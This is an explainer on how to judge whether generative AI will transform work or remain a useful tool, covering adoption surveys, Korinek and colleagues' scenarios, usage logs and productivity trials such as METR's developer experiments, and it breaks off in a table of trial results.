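# Will AI transform work at scale or settle as a useful tool? How to judge the evidence

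## What would count as transformation, and what as a useful tool

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. Many office workers first used it through ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Newer systems also work as agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent can write a program, run it and fix the errors. Businesses have adopted these systems quickly, and economists and AI developers disagree about how they will affect paid work.

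Some people expect AI to take over or rearrange so much work that whole occupations shrink within a few years. Others expect it to become a useful tool at work, like the spreadsheet or the search engine, with most jobs still in place. The same facts often seem to support both views, partly because "transform" and "tool" have no fixed meaning. Judging between the views requires defining both words by quantities that statisticians can count.

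### Tasks inside jobs

Economists who study automation begin with tasks, the individual activities that make up a job. *What will our economic future look like?*, an explainer from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the example of a nurse, who checks on patients, draws blood, triages new arrivals, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions. This is complementary use (economists often write "augmentation"), in which a person still does the task, but faster or better. If AI charts the vital signs or orders the supplies in the nurse's place, that is automation. AI also creates new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages. The hospital still employs a nurse after all these changes, so the number of automated tasks doesn't measure how many jobs are lost.

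Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Researchers produce the estimate by having people or a language model rate occupations or their tasks. Brookings, a think tank, notes in a review of this research that many occupations rank differently on exposure than on actual use. For instance, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. Readers therefore can't tell from the percentage of jobs "exposed to AI" how many of those jobs will change.

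AI may also be a general-purpose technology, a class that economists say includes electricity and the computer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) give three characteristics of such a technology: it spreads widely, it leads to further inventions, and the core technology keeps improving. They think AI appears to have all three. That doesn't settle the dispute, because electricity also has these characteristics and took decades to change how factories ran.

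### Four things to measure

Intensity of use is the share of working hours or tasks that involve AI. It differs from adoption, which counts a worker or firm as a user whether they use AI constantly or occasionally, and the gap between the two is large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates that in mid-2026 AI was used in 14% of the US economy's tasks, weighted by what workers earn from them. It assumes that people or firms used AI about 10% of the times those tasks came up. Together, these figures imply that AI was used in 1.4% of all the individual pieces of work done in the economy. The paper calls the 14% conservative because it counts assistive use at half weight and excludes tasks where AI is little used. Even at several times that level, AI would be involved in only a small part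 of the country's work.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the United States it has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, so an AI boom would have to beat that pace. Output per hour can rise just because firms buy more equipment, so economists also calculate total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery buys each baker a second oven, its labour productivity rises, but its total factor productivity rises only if the same bakers and ovens produce more bread. The difference matters during a data-centre boom, when heavy spending on machines can raise output per hour even if few people have learned to use AI well.

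Employment in exposed occupations is more revealing than total employment, because people who lose office work may find work elsewhere. In one scenario from Korinek and colleagues, employment in what they call cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work, about 62% of US employment) falls by 4% by 2030, yet overall unemployment reaches only 4.6%. Comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones shows the shift and helps avoid blaming AI for a downturn that affects everyone. The comparison does depend on how accurately occupations are rated for exposure.

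The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60% in the United States by the conventional estimate. When a firm automates a task, the money it used to pay in wages goes to whoever owns the software and computers, and the labour share tends to fall, but workers as a group need not be poorer. In the most extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the labour share drops to about 45%, but GDP ends up 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Total labour income is then 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60 of GDP without AI, almost unchanged. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, treats this as the central point about redistribution: a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth as much as before. But an unchanged total can still leave many workers worse off. In the same scenario, pay in cognitive occupations ends 11.5% below its course without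 AI, pay in all other occupations ends 34% above it, and far more people are out of work.

The three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues make a convenient benchmark because one model generates all the figures. The figures shouldn't be read as a neutral forecast, since the researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios and work for a company that sells AI. The table gives each scenario's values for the United States in 2030; the two higher unemployment rates come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

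| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 point higher | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

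AI will have settled as a useful tool if, by the early 2030s, the economy resembles the modest column. People would use AI widely but for a small part of their work, output per hour would grow about as fast as in past decades, exposed occupations would employ roughly as many people as they would have without AI, and the labour share would stay close to 60%. This would still be a significant change, which Anthropic compares to the effect of the internet. AI will have fully transformed work if the economy resembles the extreme column, where AI does close to a third of all work, growth is several times its usual rate, exposed occupations shrink fast, and the labour share falls by ten percentage points or more.

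A definition of transformation should include a deadline, because without one no evidence could count against the claim that a transformation is about to begin. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), points out that a transformation over three years is a different policy problem from one over twenty, since workers have time to adapt to a slow transformation, while a fast one displaces many of them at once.

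### Outcomes in between

The four measures need not move together, and two combinations deserve names of their own.

Work can be reorganised without mass job loss. The substantial column describes roughly this case, and a small-scale version has already been recorded in Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in these occupations had encouraged chatbot use or invested in it. About 17% of chatbot users at those workplaces had taken on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, compared with 8% of users whose employers had done nothing. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users had fared no differently in earnings or hours from comparable workers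 who did not use chatbots, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. The records show that work can change while pay and hours stay the same, but they stop in December 2024, before agents were in wide use, and don't show how long this can last. Humlum and Vestergaard themselves think reorganisation comes well before any effect on earnings.

Conversely, people can lose work while the economy gains little. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Suppose an insurer pays clerks $100,000 a year to answer routine letters and finds an AI service that will do it for $95,000. If the insurer switches, the clerks lose $100,000 a year in wages and the economy saves $5,000.

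The equations from Korinek and colleagues allow a rough version of the same sum for a whole country. In the substantial scenario AI does 12% of all work, three quarters of that is automation, and new tasks replace a quarter of what people lose. The net loss is 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 7% of the work people are paid for. The gain in total factor productivity is approximately the labour share, times the share of work done with AI, times the cost saving on each piece of work:

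0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

The productivity gain is about 3%. The saving of 0.45 is in logarithms and means a cost cut of roughly 36%. If AI were only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, with a saving of 0.05, displacement would still be 7%, but the productivity gain would shrink to 0.4%. A reader who looked only at productivity would then conclude that AI had stayed a minor tool, even though many office workers were looking for other jobs.

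### Who expects what

The forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is near the extreme column. He predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Humlum and Vestergaard report. The forecast by Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is near the modest column. He estimated that AI will be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years, raising GDP by around 1%, according to MIT Sloan. In a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) published in translation, he still expected AI to take over less than 5% of work.

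The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to classify. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and say they expect profound effects. They reject the common reading of their phrase "AI as normal technology" to mean that little will happen. They argue that the effects will come slowly even if the technology improves fast. On the definitions above, they predict something close to "tool" for the early 2030s, and possibly a transformation later.

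### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation helps distinguish two outcomes only if it is more likely under one than the other. A transformation would involve wide adoption, but people also adopt useful tools widely, so a high adoption rate alone does little to show which is happening.

Odds make the idea exact. Take the odds on "tool" against "transformation" before the observation and multiply them by the ratio of the two probabilities; the product is the odds afterwards. Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. A reader starts at even odds, and total employment in 2026 turns out to be stable. Suppose that stability had a probability of 0.9 if AI stays a tool, and 0.8 if a transformation is coming later, since a change that is still some years off would leave 2026 mostly undisturbed. Then:

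odds on "tool" = 1 × (0.9 / 0.8) = 1.125

probability of "tool" = 1.125 / 2.125 ≈ 53%

After the year of stable employment, the reader's probability for "tool" rises from 50% to about 53%. For someone who started at 80%, it would rise to about 82%. Unstable employment would have been stronger evidence. It had a probability of 0.1 under "tool" and 0.2 under "transformation", so it would have halved the odds of "tool" and lowered its probability from 50% to 33%.

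Ten stable months are not ten independent trials, because if a transformation is still two years away, all ten are stable for the same reason. They therefore don't justify multiplying the odds by 1.125 ten times, which would raise the reader's estimate to 76%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.8, and people disagree about what that number should be. Brookings calls any finding from current data a weak signal about the future, because lasting effects would probably take years to appear and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. Korinek and colleagues say the muted labour-market data fit both their modest scenario and the early stages of a more extreme one, since their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. But that timing is partly an assumption, because they start every scenario from the same mid-2026 values. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft told Anthropic that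 the modest scenario already understates what is visible in the data. A reader who believes that an approaching transformation would probably have disturbed employment by now would put this probability well below 0.8. At 0.45, the same stable year would shift even odds to two to one in favour of "tool".

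## Measuring how many people and firms use AI, and how much

At the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the surveys behind these figures. All three can be right because each survey measures something different. To interpret them, a reader needs to know who answered, whether large firms were given more weight than small ones, how AI was defined, and how often someone had to use it to count as a user.

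### Why the published rates disagree

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". Each firm counts once, so a two-person café counts as much as a supermarket chain. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up only 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of jobs. If all those large firms used AI and no others did, the Census rate would be 0.9%, even though more than half of employees would work for a firm that used AI.

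The Census rate has since risen. It was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper that the news site TechInformed summarised. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that it had reached a quarter by December.

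*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the rate of AI use from 18% to 32% in Census answers from November 2025 to January 2026. Allen thinks much of the gap between 18% and 78% arises because large firms use AI most and count for more in the survey that produced the 78%. But weighting the Census data closes only 14 of the 60 points, so other differences between the surveys must matter a good deal.

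One difference is who answers the survey. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives. The same answers contribute to the 69% that NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) gives for firms in four countries. Executives may know more about AI in their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, where about a tenth of respondents answer "do not know". But Allen points out that executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

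Estimates of AI use also depend on how a survey defines AI. In the executive survey, only 54% of the workforce had an employer that used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A bank whose only AI is a machine-learning system for detecting fraud would count towards the 78% but not the 54%. The Census Bureau also changed its wording in November 2025. It had asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", so a factory whose marketing staff wrote with ChatGPT could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. After the change, the reported rate among manufacturers rose by 7.5 points, to about two and a half times its old level. Poleg, who charts the Census series, warns against treating such a jump as pure growth.

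Surveys of workers differ mostly in how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives three rates for US employees in August 2026: 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. The same survey could therefore support a headline that about half of employees use AI or that one in six do. Daily use was 44% in technology but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

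Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a blunter question in their Real-Time Population Survey: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the wording and the quarterly results. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers said yes, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Gallup is the safer guide to how many people use AI because it recruits its panel by random sampling, while Bick and colleagues use a commercial online panel and weight the answers to match the workforce. Their survey has the advantage of also covering hours of use.

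| Who answers | When | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once (Census Bureau) | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | AI in a business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | AI in a business function | 32% |
| Executives, weighted by employees (Atlanta Fed) | Nov 2025 | Any AI | 78% |
| The same executives | Nov 2025 | Large language models | 54% |
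| Workers (Bick and colleagues) | Aug 2026 | Generative AI for the job | 40.5% |
| Employees (Gallup) | Aug 2026 | AI at work, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| The same employees | Aug 2026 | AI at work, daily | 16% |

### From adoption to intensity

Bick and colleagues estimate how much of the country's work involves AI, which none of these rates measures. They ask people who used generative AI in the past week how many hours they used it and how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. People who did not use AI count as zero. In August 2026, workers spent 5.3% of all work hours using generative AI and reported saving time equal to 2.1% of all work hours.

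Three inputs produce the last figure:

time saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours with AI × time saved per hour with AI

If users work about as many hours as other people, they spend 5.3 / 40.5, or about 13%, of their hours with AI. They save 2.1 / 5.3, or about 0.4 hours, for each of those hours. So:

0.405 × 0.13 × 0.40 ≈ 0.021

In a 40-hour week, the average user spends a little over five hours using AI and saves about two. Across all workers, including those who never use AI, the average saving is about 50 minutes a week. A survey of about 3,000 US employees, run by the same team as the four-country executive survey, found that they used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. That is 4.5% of a 40-hour week, reasonably close to 5.3%.

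The total moves a lot when one input changes:

| Change to the August 2026 figures | Time saved, share of all work hours |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Count Gallup's 53% as the users | 2.8% |
| Count only Gallup's 16% daily users | 0.8% |
| Users spend twice as many hours with AI | 4.2% |
| Users save half as much time as they think | 1.1% |
| Every worker uses AI as current users do | 5.2% |

The two rows with Gallup's figures combine adoption from one survey with hours from another, which is a common mistake. Gallup's 53% includes people who open a chatbot a few times a year, and they can't be spending 13% of their hours on it. Daily users probably spend more than 13%. The time saved per hour is the least reliable input, because people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

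The last row matters most for judging whether AI will transform work. Even if every worker in the country used AI as much as today's users do, it would save only about 5% of work hours. A much larger effect would require people to use AI for more of their work or to save more time when they use it.

Use is also limited within most occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but the share passed 70% in only one occupation in six and for no task. Many people therefore don't use AI even though colleagues doing almost the same work do.

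This could mean that AI has a lot of room to spread, or that many people have tried it and found it unhelpful. Bick and colleagues lean towards the first reading, since experienced users apply AI to more tasks and people who use it for one task tend to try it on others. They suggest that learning the tool takes effort at first, but each further use takes little. Their evidence fits that account but doesn't prove it, because enthusiasts might both start earlier and use AI for more tasks.

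### Automation and complementary use in one company's logs

Surveys of how many hours people use AI don't show whether it helps them with a task or does it for them. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tries to distinguish the two by having a model classify samples of real conversations. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only passes back corrections ("make it more casual"). It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn from it.

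The share of use that is automation depends heavily on how people access the model. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found automation in about 50% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website, and in 77% of business use through the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. For example, a program can use the API to sort thousands of customer emails overnight with no person in the conversation.

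By February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly on the website, and automation had fallen sharply in the API data, as Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Learning curves* edition. That looks like a move away from automation, but coding work was also moving from the website to more automated API workflows. Automation can therefore fall in both channels and still rise overall. Suppose it falls from 50% to 48% on the website and from 77% to 70% in the API, while the API grows from a fifth of all use to a half. The total then rises from about 55% to 59%. (The shares of use and the later rates are invented.)

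The June 2026 edition gives more direct evidence of delegation. Anthropic (2026) compared its general-purpose apps with Claude Code, its agent for programming, and rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the general-purpose apps, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

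These logs cover one company's customers, who are unusual. Roughly 30% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. The logs also exclude people who don't use Claude, so they can't show what share of a task, an occupation or a country's work AI does. A classifier usually can't see a user's occupation, so it puts work from many different jobs under the same generic label. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. When they compared their survey with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4.

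"Automation" in the logs also does not necessarily mean that AI has displaced anyone's work. If a shop owner has Claude translate a menu, that takes work from a translator only if the owner would otherwise have paid one. The logs record automation even if the owner would otherwise have translated the menu badly alone or left it untranslated.

### Is AI use settling or still spreading?

When a tool settles into work, the number of users may keep growing for a while, but existing users' hours with it level off and they keep using it for the same few tasks. If AI is still spreading into work, people who already use it should spend more of their hours with it each year, try it on more tasks and hand more tasks over to it completely.

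The Bick survey comes closest to measuring this. The figures for late 2024 and May 2026 come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which publishes the survey's results. Its FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises them. The third row is hours divided by users.

| | Late 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI | 31.0% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
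| Share of all work hours with AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of users' hours with AI | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Time saved, share of all work hours | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Almost all the growth in hours of AI use up to May 2026 came from new users. The average user spent about the same share of the week with AI as in late 2024, despite much better models, as we would expect if AI were settling as a useful tool. But early users may have increased their use while lighter use by newcomers kept the average flat. If those who joined after late 2024 used AI for only 8% of their hours, the earlier users must have gone from 13% to nearly 17% by May 2026. The survey can't show whether this happened because it questions a new sample each time.

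The fall between May and August 2026 is harder to interpret. The adoption rate fell by almost five points, whereas chance alone would usually move it by no more than two or three, given about 3,500 workers in each wave. The cause could be a real decline or a change in who joined the online panel. Other surveys found increases. Gallup found more users in August 2026 than in February, when the share was 50% (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Polling by the research group Epoch AI found that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8% in March to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

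Single dips have misled people before. In late 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy" after its employment-weighted estimate from the old Census question fell one point to 11%. Adoption in the Bick survey also fell, from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024, then rose for six quarters in a row. One more survey wave at around 40% would be much better evidence that adoption has peaked.

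Gallup's figures also show people using AI more often. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily, so 22% of users were daily users. A year later, the figures were 53% and 16%, so 30% of users were daily users. Hours per user could still have stayed flat if people now ask AI several quick questions a day instead of having one long session a week.

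In the latest data, AI looks like a tool that is still spreading to more people and more working days but does not yet take up much more of the average user's time. Employees' accounts fit this. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users mostly report spending less time on searching and writing, with no change in collaboration or mental effort.

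*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of deepening AI use. By August 2026, AI agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few other firms are likely to be close to this yet, because Anthropic builds and sells these agents. Counting the hours people spend using AI can miss much of the work agents do. Someone who gives an agent a job before lunch and checks the result afterwards may report ten minutes of AI use, even if the agent worked for an hour. As agents spread, hours per user could stay flat while people delegate far more of their work.

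## Measuring how much AI speeds up individual tasks

US workers told Bick and colleagues that they saved about 0.4 hours for every hour they used AI. If this guess is right, work that took an hour with AI would have taken about 1.4 hours without it, so AI cut the time by about 29%. Researchers can test such guesses with randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI.

### What a randomised trial can establish

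A randomised trial assigns AI to people or tasks at random, so the two groups differ only by chance and in their access to AI. The difference in their average time or quality is therefore an estimate of AI's effect. Simply comparing AI users with everyone else could overstate that effect, because faster workers may take up new software sooner. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory trials, which isolate the effect under controlled conditions, from field trials, which show how people behave in their real jobs.

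Chance can still put more of the fast workers in one group, especially in a small trial, so researchers report a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more, AI may have helped a lot, a little or not at all.

Headlines use "40% faster" to mean either 40% less time per task or 40% more output per hour, so readers also need to check which is meant. The first is a larger gain, because someone who finishes a task in 40% less time can do 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many per hour, a 67% rise in output.

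### The first studies, and why novices often gained most

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first coding trials, run in mid-2022. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Everyone had to write the same toy web server, and faster work earned higher pay. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, or 56% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The trial measured code quality only with twelve automatic tests. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

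In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and gave ChatGPT to half of the participants. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40%. Quality rose by 18% and the differences between workers shrank, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

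The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. The study compared workers who already had the assistant with others who were still waiting for it. Access wasn't randomised, so the comparison depends on the company not having chosen the early groups for reasons that also affected their later performance. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers, while the best workers gained little in speed and their quality slipped slightly.

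Brynjolfsson and colleagues think novices gained most because the AI had learned from the chats of good workers. Its suggested replies give a new worker the benefit of a colleague's experience, but an expert probably knew the answer already. Several of their findings fit this explanation. Weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones, and those who followed the suggestions closely gained more. Workers also kept some of the improvement when the assistant was offline, so they had learned something from it.

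Novices don't always gain the most, however. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), studies of different tools disagree about whether beginners or experts benefit more. A beginner gains from a good suggestion but may not recognise a bad one, so who benefits more depends partly on how often the tool is wrong.

### Newer trials, including agents

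Several newer trials test whether AI lets people do work they have no training for. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Pro accounts to a randomly chosen group of 673 German IT apprentices. The apprentices with AI scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher than the others on two tasks beyond their curriculum, and up to 44 points higher on a task within it. The comparison group had no internet access, as in their official exams, so an ordinary web search might have provided part of the gain.

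*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a similar trial in which 573 consultants tried data science tasks outside their skills. ChatGPT raised their scores, but not to the level of expert data scientists. Afterwards, the consultants were no better at answering technical questions without it.

Trials of agents that carry out whole assignments are much rarer. As late as May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* described every productivity study in its literature review as a test of older tools, which complete code or hold a conversation. The largest exception is an August 2024 trial in customer service at Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). The company randomly divided 647 workers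 into two groups. One group handled all its chats as usual. In the other, an agent handled the standardised chats from start to finish while the worker supervised it and dealt with everything else.

Chats that the agent was eligible to handle became 16.8% shorter. But only 5.8% of chats were eligible, and the average across all chats fell by just 3.2%. Even most of that small gain seems to have come from chats that people still handled alone. These became 1.8% shorter, apparently because workers with an agent switched away from them less often. On a rough count that treats all chats as equally long, the two contributions are:

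agent's chats: 0.058 × 16.8% ≈ 1.0%

people's own chats: 0.942 × 1.8% ≈ 1.7%

The agent resolved 35% of its chats without help, and these were 65% shorter than similar chats with a person. When a worker had to take over because of a technical problem the agent couldn't solve, the chat lasted 19% longer than if a person had handled it from the start. When the worker took over after the customer had become frustrated, it lasted 41% longer. Customers rated the eligible chats 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The saving in working time may be larger than the chat lengths suggest, because the agent's supervisor can serve other customers while it works alone.

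Agents can also slow people down. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a very small industry test in which robotics developers with an agent finished only 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit and took at least as long on every task as colleagues without one. By contrast, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that agents working alone took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed, though someone may still need to check the results.

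### METR's two experiments with experienced developers

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial that most sharply contradicted the early results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

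Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (interval +2% to +39%). Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who made forecasts for the trial were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. Some developers found the work less tiring with AI, which may be why it felt faster.

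Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they had little to gain from help and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these experts to all programmers, and think their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

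People sometimes underestimate how much time AI saves them. In the Copilot trial, participants guessed that the tool had raised their productivity by 35%, much less than the trial measured. Because such estimates can be too high or too low, no standard correction can be applied to survey answers to work out the actual time saved.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new recruits 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks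 because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. With AI, eight of them take 1.8 hours and two take half an hour, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.4, a saving of 23%. If the developer leaves the two half-hour tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

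The other problems don't all bias the estimate in the same direction:

| Problem in the second experiment | Effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users refuse to take part | Too small |
| Participants hold back tasks that suit AI | Too small |
| Pay drops from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small, since more keen users stay away |
| Some developers abandon tasks they have to do without AI | Too small if they abandon the slowest ones |
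| Developers do other work while agents run | Too small if they count the waiting time, too large if they leave out time spent directing or checking the agents |
| The finished work differs in quality | Too small if AI-assisted work is better, too large if it is worse |

METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, though it regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Its assumptions were chosen to favour a high figure, but the estimate still relied on data from the developers who took part, so 20% is too low if those who stayed away gain far more than any participant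 did.

### How results on tasks mislead

Self-reports are now the most plentiful evidence about current tools, and they give the largest numbers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

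Part of the difference between speed and value comes from people changing what they work on. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pieces of code, one hour each. AI then halves the time for code. The old day's work now takes six hours, so productivity on it rises by 8 / 6 − 1 = 33%. But the engineer may use the freed time to write eight pieces of code and the same four documents. That day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the apparent gain is 50%. If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value is between 33% and 50%.

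A survey question about how long the same work would have taken without AI measures the higher figure. That figure can be far too high when people do things only because AI has made them easy, such as building an elaborate dashboard that hardly anyone needs. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, 59% of respondents said the week's tasks had produced experiments and learning with no tangible value yet. Experiments can prove useful later, but the hours "saved" on them aren't yet a gain for the employer. The same caution applies to the 29% from the Bick survey.

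Trials avoid this problem when they fix the tasks in advance, but researchers often choose tasks that suit AI. The table converts the main results to time per task, assuming that working hours stayed the same in studies that counted output. The figure for developers at three large firms comes from field trials by Cui and colleagues. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that the 4,867 people in these trials completed 26% more tasks with AI. The figure for product design comes from *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), where the saving ranged from almost nothing on one task to 32% on another.

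| Work | Who chose the tasks | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Toy web server | Researchers | −56% |
| Professional writing | Researchers | −40% |
| Product design | Researchers | −20% |
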